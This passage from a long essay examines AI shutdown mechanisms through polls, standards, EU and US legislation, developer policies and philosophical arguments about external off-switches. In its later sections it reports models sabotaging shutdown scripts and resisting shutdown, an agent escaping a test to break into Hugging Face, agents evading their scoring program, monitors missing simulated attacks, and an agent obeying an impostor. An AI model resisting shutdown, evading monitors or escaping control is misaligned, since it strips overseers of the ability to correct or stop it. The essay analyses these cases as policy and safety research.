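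*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Fifteen percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public. But both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short.

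People who are optimistic about AI can therefore still want to be able to stop it, much as a pilot who expects to land safely still wants Auto GCAS on board. The gap in expectations between experts and the public could still affect a design, because two people who agree completely about the harms would set a shutdown mechanism differently if one thought an accident ten times as likely.

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, nearly the same as in 2024 but up from 37% in November 2021. Experts' views may have changed more since 2024, because experts follow the technology more closely. Experts are also an imperfect stand-in for designers, since an AI expert may never have written a stop rule.

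### Choices in unavoidable crashes

Designers who wanted to copy the public's judgement would have to choose which public to copy. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website to decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. For example, the car might hit an elderly pedestrian or swerve into a barrier and kill a young passenger. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

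In most places, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and many of its neighbours. People in countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Jakesch and colleagues cite the study as evidence that ethical preferences vary with a country's institutions and culture, and they expect a survey of values outside the West to find sharper disagreements than theirs did.

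The main criticism is that choices in such stylised dilemmas are a poor guide to policy. Participants knew exactly who was in the road and who would die. The Cruise taxi's software didn't identify the woman in front of it as a pedestrian, so a rule about her age would have been useless. The important decision in San Francisco was whether to move the car after the impact, and the website had no question like that. Its scenarios begin after the brakes, a car's most basic fail-safe, have failed.

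The format also forced people to choose between victims. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that most people, when given the option, said a car should treat everybody equally. The answers about illegal crossing show why designers should be careful with such preferences. The woman the taxi dragged had crossed against the signal, and hardly anybody would conclude that she deserved less care.

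Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should know what the public thinks, since people may refuse to use cars whose ethics they reject. They didn't propose programming the results directly into cars. Using the data to inform policy seems reasonable. The data also helps a manufacturer predict complaints, though it doesn't show which would be justified.

### Off-switches

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June online poll of 1,007 likely American voters. 86% agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," 6% disagreed and 9% weren't sure. Support was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%), but lower among voters under 35 (74%).

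TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes the institute as a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. The institute drew its sample from opt-in panels and weighted the answers to match the electorate. Neither its advocacy nor its sampling is likely to explain a majority of 80 points, but the question itself may explain some of it.

The AI Policy Institute's report on its own poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism. The mechanisms the report lists are controls on the chips that AI needs, controls on a model in use (such as revoking access to it), and cutting off a data centre's power. Voters who gave the same answer may therefore have imagined different mechanisms, such as pulling a plug or licensing chips.

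Most of the poll's policy questions included an opposing argument, but this one didn't. It didn't mention that a switch might stop a system a hospital depended on, or that somebody might press it by mistake. Respondents also weren't asked how many needless stops they would accept to prevent one disaster, which is what a designer would most need to know. The 86% is good evidence that voters want somebody to be able to stop these systems, but it doesn't help in deciding when to stop them.

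A more specific proposal, to give the federal government authority to block a risky system, was nearly as popular. It had 80% support in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults. The same survey suggests that many people wouldn't want to leave the matter to designers, since 43% said regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies and only 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public.

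### Pauses

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked about a ban "for the time being" on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had shown that they would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%.

Both questions described the ban in almost the same way, so at least 42% of the voters chose it in one question but not in the other. These answers are consistent, since a voter can prefer safety measures to a ban and a ban to nothing. But a campaigner could quote one result alone to claim that most voters want a ban, or the other to claim that few do.

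Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports responses to a proposal, attributed to some experts, to temporarily pause development of systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. The question offered no alternative. Of 1,509 adults, 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% weren't sure. Support was close to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation, perhaps because people who hear of no other safeguard assume there won't be one.

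Polls about the speed of AI development give similar results and are less sensitive to the alternatives offered. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% held this view, 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said "too fast". About 8 in 10 also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

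CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September survey of 2,051 adults, most wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the United States had to compete with China.

### Trust in a machine's ethics

People are much less willing to leave moral decisions to the machine itself. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Only 23% said a great deal or a fair amount, while 64% said not much or not at all. On complex ethical decisions, 10% thought AI was better than professionals and 58% thought it was worse. By comparison, 47% thought AI was better than professionals at translating languages.

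Respondents expected little to change over the next decade. When asked to look ten years ahead, 13% thought AI would be better than professionals at complex ethical decisions and 56% thought it would be worse. They also expected no improvement in translation, so their answers may not reflect much thought about where the technology is going.

Opinions reported in surveys matter to a hospital that wants to replace a nurse's override with a model's judgement, because most of its patients would probably object even if the model made fewer mistakes than the nurse. But these opinions are hardly evidence about whether a language model understands why an overdose is wrong.

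### When the designers disagree

Surveys measure what groups think, but a group of designers may have no single judgement for a fail-safe to inherit. Suppose three designers replace the pump's old limit with a better rule: stop the pump if the rate is dangerous for this patient and he hasn't accepted the risk. They apply it to the case of the dying patient, whose chart contains an old, ambiguous note about his wishes.

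| Designer | Is the rate dangerous for him? | Has he failed to accept the risk? | Should the pump stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each designer's views are consistent, but if they settle the two conditions by majority vote and code the results, the pump will stop even though two of the three think it should keep running. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that meets a few modest requirements can always avoid such conflicts.

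It is therefore unclear whether this is a false stop. Most of the designers would agree with the code if a survey asked them about the two conditions, but most would disagree with it if the survey asked about the patient. They could vote on this patient's case directly and let his pump run, but they would still need a rule for patients they don't yet know about.

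## What laws, standards and company rules require of shutdown mechanisms

Lawmakers, engineering standards committees and companies that write rules for their own models have the same difficulty as the three pump designers, because they too write rules for cases they haven't seen. They settle some questions about triggers, safe states and overrides in advance, and leave the rest to whoever is present when a case arises. Their documents are good evidence of what they intended, but not of how any mechanism behaves. For example, a hospital's written limit of 10 mg an hour doesn't show that its pumps stop above that rate.

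### Engineering standards

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, covers devices such as the red button beside a conveyor belt. It requires that a person be able to trigger the stop with a single action. The standard sets no measurable level of danger at which to stop the machine, so the person at the machine judges whether something is wrong.

The designers may have the button cut the power at once, or use the power to brake the machine before cutting it, which suits a heavy drum that would otherwise keep spinning. The standard requires them to design the stop so that nobody has to think through its effects before pressing the button. This is sensible when a colleague's sleeve catches in the rollers, but it wouldn't suit the hypothetical infusion pump, because a nurse ought to think about the effects before stopping a dying patient's painkiller.

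Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine. Someone has to reset it and then give a separate start command. This makes it easier to stop the machine by mistake than to restart it by mistake, which is consistent with how industrial standards generally favour stopping.

ISO 13850 also treats emergency stops as a supplement to other safeguards and never as a substitute. A manufacturer can't leave a blade uncovered because there is an emergency stop next to it, since the stop helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and can reach it. An AI developer that tested a model less because it could always switch the model off would be making the mistake that the standard prohibits for machinery.

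Autonomous machines often run with nobody nearby to stop them. IEEE's fail-safe standard for them, P7009, appeared in its final form in 2024 as IEEE 7009. It sets out ways to measure, test and certify how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Suppose a delivery drone is designed to land immediately if it loses contact with its operator. Engineers could show that it does so in 99 out of 100 trials, but its designers still have to judge whether landing immediately is safe, which depends on whether the drone is over a field or a motorway.

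### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and sorting emergency patients by urgency. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

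The Act doesn't define a safe state, so a program's maker has to work out when a halt is safe. For example, stopping the program that sorts a hospital's emergency patients is safe only if staff can take over, because the patients still need sorting.

Article 14 doesn't specify when a system must be shut down either, and leaves that decision to the overseer's judgement. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output in any particular situation. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the maker must enable her to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and resist the tendency to trust machines too much. Under another article, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the off-switch game's terms, these duties are meant to keep her error rate low. They don't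 settle whether her manager may tell her to switch the system back on.

Companies don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

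### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, lawmakers and officials have proposed several ways to require shutdown mechanisms for advanced AI, and the proposals differ on who should decide.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Grounds | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed kind of incident has occurred | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
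| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The developer | People are losing control of the system | One senator blocked a fast-track request on 16 September |
| Frontier Act (House) | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A sponsor outlined changes on 19 November |
| California recommendations | State officials, if the company refuses to act | An emergency involving a dangerous model | Legislators could propose bills from 7 December |

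In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited two incidents. In the first, they said, an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the second, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic models with advanced hacking skills.

The sponsors' text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would cover a company only if it offers others a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. These figures are only a measurable proxy for danger. The bill would not cover a start-up with a very capable model and no revenue yet, or a company that kept such a model for its own use. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

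The companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down entirely. The Secretary could order any of these after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
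- concealment, in which the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Sabotage, concealment and loss of control can all happen before anybody gets hurt, so the Secretary wouldn't always have to wait for a disaster. But a serious risk alone isn't enough for an emergency order. The bill mentions credible risk only in describing what companies might have to be able to do, although Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

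The bill's definition of loss of control is broad enough to include a system acting against its operator's instructions in a high-stakes setting. Suppose a hospital instructs a covered language model never to let the pump exceed 10 mg an hour, and the model lets the dying patient receive 14. This probably counts as loss of control, even if the hospital would have agreed with the model had anyone there seen the patient. Like the pump limit, the definition has no exception for good reasons. That may well be intentional, since a model that disobeys for a good reason could later disobey for a bad one. The Secretary could still decide not to issue an order, and any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

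The bill doesn't count incidents during structured testing. This is defensible because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests on purpose, and a law that treated every instance as an emergency would discourage them from looking for it. But the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover it. Advanced hacking skills don't count either, unless the system hides them. The bill might therefore not have covered either of the cases its sponsors cited.

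A company would have to obey an order even while contesting it. It could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that asked at the last moment could therefore wait a week for an answer about a false stop, although it could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

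The bill is more careful about the safe state than its name suggests. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. After an order, the company would have to warn users as far as practicable and keep the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A mistaken shutdown could then be reversed, though this wouldn't undo any harm to people who depended on the model while it was off. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

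### The Emergency Button bills

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave companies in control of the shutdown switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, arguing that such an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. He asked: "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House eight days later, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

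A law can answer part of Paul's objection by covering only the largest developers, as Lieu's bill does. But a small firm's prescription software may run on a large developer's model. If so, shutting down the model would also stop the software, whether or not anyone had considered the patients.

The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an imminent risk (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The Secretary could therefore act before anything had gone wrong, which would avoid some missed stops. But somebody would have to decide how probable a catastrophe must be before the Secretary acts, just as somebody has to set the threshold for the pump's alarm.

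### California's order and recommendations

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. He returned to the idea in *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026, but the order doesn't require a shutdown mechanism. It gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, after considering whether they would be technically feasible and effective. One possible change was a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable ones, which an independent organisation would continually check. Unlike a written promise, such checks could supply evidence about behaviour. The only audit specified in Lieu's bill comes after an emergency order, so it couldn't find a broken switch before the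 emergency.

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut down a model in an emergency. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could overrule it and order a shutdown. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations therefore follow ISO 13850's principle that the switch should be one safeguard among several.

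All this depends on independent testers. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing non-profit METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. The expert panel suggested that state officials might assign the auditors instead.

The recommendations are not law, and Congress could limit what California does with them. As introduced, the Frontier Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November outline would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one.

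### Who decides, what stops and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The proposals do name someone who could order a stop, but they differ on who should have that power. A developer knows its system best but loses money by stopping it. An official wouldn't lose revenue, but may have to rely on the developer to explain what has happened.

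It is less clear what the switch would shut off. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that people would have to find all of it before shutting it down. A developer can stop a model on its own servers but can't easily stop copies others have downloaded.

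Stopping too much is also a danger. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security firm, warned that businesses could lose essential processes overnight if somebody used the switch too aggressively or without clear standards. A narrower switch would help by letting an operator halt one misbehaving agent and leave the hospital's other software running. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells one that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. But in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

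The proposals also differ on when a system can be stopped. Lieu's bill requires an incident first, which gives a court something definite to review but may allow the first serious harm. A threshold of "imminent catastrophic risk" could justify an earlier stop, but a company would find it hard to prove afterwards that a catastrophe had never been close, and the official who stopped the system could rarely show what would otherwise have happened.

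### What developers ask of their models

These laws and bills bind companies. Anthropic and OpenAI also write documents describing how they want their models to respond when somebody tries to stop them, and use these documents in training.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, its family of language models, in January 2026. In it, the company asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may openly disagree with a decision to stop it, as a conscientious objector might, but it should not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid being stopped.

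Anthropic's main stated reason is that its training methods are imperfect, so Claude could have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it. Accepting shutdown should usually sacrifice little if Claude's values are good, and it may let people avert a disaster if they are bad. A Claude that resisted shutdown might still do no harm, but only because its values happened to be good. Anthropic can't yet reliably tell what values a model has, so it prefers accepting shutdown as the policy that works tolerably well either way.

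Anthropic has decided to accept some false stops. It asks Claude to accept shutdown even when resisting would be the right thing to do. The company hopes that such cases are rare but admits that it may be wrong. It also asks Claude to accept shutdown even if Claude finds the argument for doing so unconvincing. Anthropic explains its reasoning at length because it would like Claude to understand and agree, but it doesn't want the off-switch to depend on that. This is prudent if bad arguments can sway a model, as Wang, Yue and Sun found they can.

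The constitution also says that if somebody has stolen Claude's weights, or Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist being shut down. Passivity is a fallback for such cases, and Anthropic warns elsewhere in the constitution that being unhelpful in ordinary use is never automatically safe.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, takes a more rule-like approach. It forbids models from adopting goals of their own, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. One reason is that a model may pursue the wrong objective because of flawed training, a trick by a third party or a misunderstanding. For example, a model asked to clean up a user's desktop might delete all his files.

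For models that work by themselves over long periods, the Spec requires a shutdown timer that sets when the model must stop unless somebody explicitly renews its permission. Time is easy to measure, and the timer works even if nobody notices a problem. But it runs out regardless of what the model is doing. If that happens while a model is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, stopping could leave doctors without half of them, so somebody has to plan a safe stopping point.

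Neither document shows how often a model complies. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down while solving a series of maths problems. o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. The setting was artificial and o3 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But only tests of this kind can show whether training has produced the disposition a company describes.

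### Conversations that Claude can end

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. The company did this mainly because it was unsure whether models have interests of their own and wanted an easy precaution in case they do. Claude may end a conversation when the user asks it to, or as a last resort when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation.

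Anthropic included an exception that Claude should not end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or other people. A closed conversation is a reasonable safe state for most abusive exchanges, but a suicidal user may be abusive too, and ending the conversation could leave them with nobody to talk to. Anthropic anticipated this false stop, whereas the pump's designers failed to anticipate the case of the dying patient. The exception still depends on Claude recognising the risk, and people in despair don't always mention it.

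The user can also get round a mistaken stop by opening a new conversation at once, or by editing an earlier message and continuing from there. This makes a false stop much less serious than one by a pump that nobody can override, which is a good reason to let a model with imperfect judgement make the decision.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed how its staff respond to its own agents. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

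The important part of the rule is that a responder who suspects a false alarm but hasn't confirmed it must pause the agent. The rule also limits debate to half an hour. That may be too long if an agent is already copying stolen passwords, although OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

Many simultaneous alerts would test the rule as the blackout tested Waymo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can clear 6 alerts in half an hour and 20 false ones arrive together. They would have to pause 14 harmless activities. That might waste a night's research, which is much less serious than blocking a junction, so a default of stopping makes more sense here than it did for the robotaxis, though it would make less sense if the agents were running a hospital's pharmacy.

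The rule does nothing about a danger that the monitor misses. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed half of them in all ten tests and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic's system is different from OpenAI's, but any rule for responding to alerts has the same limit.

OpenAI says it aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Under such procedures, nobody would have 30 minutes to review the case, and engineers would have to decide beforehand what counts as severe.

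## The ethics of building shutdown into AI systems

An autonomous shutdown procedure needs a way to decide whether an incident is severe. Engineers could leave that decision to the AI system, which has the most information about what it is doing, or to a separate mechanism that has much less. There is a good argument for using a separate mechanism, even one with no moral understanding.

### The argument for independence

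People need a stop most when the system's own judgement has failed, and a stop that depends on that judgement will probably fail with it. Suppose a language model sets the rate on the invented infusion pump. It reads a weight of 700 kilograms and chooses 60 mg an hour. If the same model then checks whether 60 mg is safe, it may well approve the rate as about right for somebody of that weight. The rule "if r > 10, stop the pump" catches the error because it ignores the weight. The same problem would arise with a moral failure, since a model that had learned to value quick discharges over patients' lives would see no reason to stop the pump.

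Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model sets a lethal rate once in 1,000 infusions. When it checks rates, it misses 5% of the lethal ones set by other people but 80% of its own, because whatever misled it the first time usually misleads it again. A lethal rate then gets through once in 1,250 infusions. A crude rule that misses 40% of lethal rates, whoever set them, lets one through only once in 2,500, so it protects patients better even though it is much worse than the model at judging other people's rates.

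This shows only that a stop shouldn't rely on the judgement of the system it stops; it could still rely on judgement from elsewhere. A nurse or a second model could provide an independent check. But a second model that learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes, and the legal scholar Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that people who supervise machines tend to defer to them even when the machines are wrong. It is at least easy to prove that a crude rule is independent.

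A capable system might also try to prevent its own shutdown. Perez points out that a language model's output becomes an action only when another program carries it out. To send an email, for example, a model produces a request, and the program that holds the account sends the message. People can therefore halt the system by revoking that program's passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. He concludes that shutdown has to depend on controls that the system can't alter, disable or bypass.

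His evidence includes a larger version of Palisade's shutdown experiment, in which Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions rather than the user's message. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the same study much less alarming. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs at first, but a plain request to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down, and again by telling them why. No task in the original study involved significant harm.

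Thorstad is right that this is weak evidence about what a system would do in a catastrophe. But the independence argument requires only that compliance depended on the wording, because someone who has to stop a system quickly can't try several phrasings.

Developers could also try to train away any motive to resist, but this can make a system less useful. Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's idea about gaps in preferences, trained agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about how long they ran. Thorstad describes a case in which an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that postpones shutdown and collect two. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral one presses it only about half the time. The neutral agent would do the same if the long run offered 100 coins, so it would average about 50. An external switch avoids this loss because it doesn't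 change the agent's goals. But it also leaves any motive to resist in place, so the switch has to be out of the agent's reach.

### When morality and safety come apart

The Oxford philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that we shouldn't count on a sufficiently moral system to stop itself whenever it should. He calls a system morally aligned if rules with a good claim to being moral guide most of what it does, and safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. A system can have one property without the other. An abusive, lying chatbot is safe if it can talk only to a few researchers who know to ignore it. A machine that aims at the greatest total welfare follows a respectable moral theory but might sacrifice human test subjects.

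Deontology, the family of theories built on duties and prohibitions, could also lead a machine to harm humanity, although it looks safer. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are far stronger than the reasons for bringing benefits. Everyone who is born suffers to some extent, so a machine that applied this principle strictly could conclude that it must not help bring people into existence. If it also expected people to use it later to settle the galaxy, it might disable humanity now to avoid doing wrong later. Most people who reached that conclusion would decide that something was wrong with the theory, but D'Alessandro doubts that we can rely on a machine to do the same.

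He gives four reasons for putting safety first when the two conflict:

- People can usually reverse a safety measure, but nobody can reverse extinction.
- The morally best outcome may not be the best outcome overall, since people have other reasons to want humanity to continue.
- There may be no moral truths for a machine to get right, and people would still have reason to protect their future.
- People may owe humanity a loyalty that justifies resisting even a wiser being. Bernard Williams imagined fair-minded aliens who judge that this part of the universe would be better without us, and thought we would be right to resist them.

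The point about reversibility seems the most useful for shutdown mechanisms, because it requires only some doubt about whether the machine has its morals right. For the machine to have them right, its makers must have chosen the right rules and instilled them reliably, and the machine must apply them correctly and approximate well where it can't apply them directly. Makers who were 95% confident of each of these four things, and treated them as independent, should be only about 81% confident of all four.

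Designers might try adding absolute prohibitions to a moral machine. D'Alessandro replies that almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any risk would leave the machine unable to act. Banning only acts above some threshold of risk is arbitrary, and it doesn't help a machine that must choose between two forbidden acts, one of which kills a thousand people and the other everybody. An external stop avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rank acts.

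D'Alessandro limits his claim to cases where the risk of catastrophe is great enough, and says that safety doesn't always trump morality. In the pump case, giving 14 mg an hour to a dying man who needs it endangers nobody else, so the priority of safety over morality can't justify leaving him in pain.

### When the stop does the harm

The dying patient's pain is a predictable result of the design. Designers who know that such patients will come, and code the stop anyway, are choosing to hurt some people to protect others, without asking either group. They could not remove this harm and keep the protection, because the rule both catches the mistyped weight and cuts off the dying man by ignoring everything about the patient except the rate.

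Other systems have the same problem. Perez notes that an abrupt stop at some chemical plants can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut them down in sequence. The US export order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, but the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

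According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Carey and Everitt want a corrigible system to ensure that shutdown causes no harm. Nobody could guarantee that for the dying patient, but the requirement seems right if it means finding the least harmful way to stop.

Cave and colleagues help show where a fixed rule is good enough. The controller of an automated factory may have a very complicated job, but if the only moral concern is that the machines halt when a person walks in, it needs no moral reasoning once it has detected the person. Judgement becomes important when several moral concerns compete and designers can't list the situations in advance. A fixed rule is therefore good enough for a rate that nobody would knowingly prescribe, but judgement is important for a rate that would be wrong for most patients and right for a few.

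The pump's designers could therefore treat these two ranges differently. Suppose no doctor would knowingly order more than 40 mg an hour. Above 40, the pump stops and nobody can override it. Between 10 and 40, it runs at 10 and calls a nurse, who confirms the higher rate or corrects it. A language model reads the chart and can request a stop at any rate, but it can't cancel one. The limits apply to the patient's total dose, so the AI system can't get around them by running two pumps.

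The patient with the mistyped weight is now as safe as before, and the dying man gets 10 mg instead of 14 for a few minutes. The patient on two drugs has a chance if the model spots the combination. Some errors would still get through, such as a nurse typing 100 kilograms instead of 70, which would raise the rate from 6 to about 8.6 without triggering anything. And if the model requested stops too often, the nurses would stop taking it seriously. But the independence argument supported only the stop at 40 and the ban on cancelling it, not making 10 an absolute limit.

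### A stop in the wrong hands

If anyone can trigger a shutdown mechanism, so can someone with bad intentions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. It calls designing a corrigible agent with ethical constraints against misuse an unsolved problem. Perez describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

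Better identity checks would have stopped the impostor, but they verify only who is giving an order. A hospital manager with a valid password might stop expensive infusions to save money, and a government might shut down a model because critics of the government found it useful. A shutdown switch gives its holder more power as it becomes more reliable and as more people depend on the system. For example, someone who could stop every pump in a hospital could hold the hospital to ransom.

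If a system can refuse any stop it judges malicious, a failure in its judgement might well lead it to classify its honest operators as malicious and refuse to stop when they most need it to. This is the independence argument again, and it is why I think Anthropic is right to ask Claude to withdraw its help from corrupt controllers without resisting shutdown.

Protection against bad operators has to come mostly from the people and rules around the machine. A hospital could let anyone at the bedside stop one pump but require two people from different departments to stop all the pumps on a ward. If each has an independent 1% chance of abusing the power, the chance that both would is 1 in 10,000. But if each is out of reach 5% of the time, then about 10% of the time the hospital can't stop the ward's pumps. Requiring two people therefore makes sense only where a delay does little harm.

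Designers should also keep the power to stop a system separate from the power to direct it. If the impostor had only been able to stop the agent, its owner would have lost some time. He did more damage because the agent also accepted his other orders.

### Is an emergency button too late?

In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz object instead that people who propose emergency buttons concentrate on keeping a system from blocking the button and say little about how anyone would know when to press it. They imagine a rescue robot that has to report the location of as many wounded people as possible and learns that it can improve its score by wounding the healthy people it meets. Even if the button works perfectly, people are already hurt by the time anyone has a reason to press it.

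They propose an "ethical core", a layer of software that runs beneath the AI system, which can't detect or change it. At random intervals, the core copies the system and connects the copy to a simulated world that matches what the system's sensors are reporting. It then gives the copy a morally difficult scenario with a known right answer while the original keeps working. If the copy passes, the core deletes or stores it. If the copy fails, a small separate program takes control of the machine, brings it to an orderly state, and freezes the original. For example, if the rescue robot's copy attacked a healthy person in the simulation, the core would stop the robot before it attacked a real person.

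Frequent checks find faults quickly but also cause needless stops. Suppose the core runs 20 tests a day. If a system has started to go wrong in 5% of scenarios, the core has a 64% chance of catching the problem within a day. If the core also fails a healthy system in one test out of 1,000, it will shut that system down needlessly about once every 50 days. That rate may be acceptable for a rescue robot on a training ground, but less so for one holding up a beam.

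Arnold and Scheutz admit that passing the tests doesn't prove a system is ethical. They would prefer to verify a system from explicit principles, and offer the core for systems whose workings nobody can fully inspect. They are less cautious about cheating. Generating a scenario together with its answer is easier than working the answer out, and they claim this holds however intelligent the system is. But a system doesn't need to solve every scenario if it can tell it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Perez reports that models in shutdown experiments often suspect a test, and that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents tried to evade the program that scored them.

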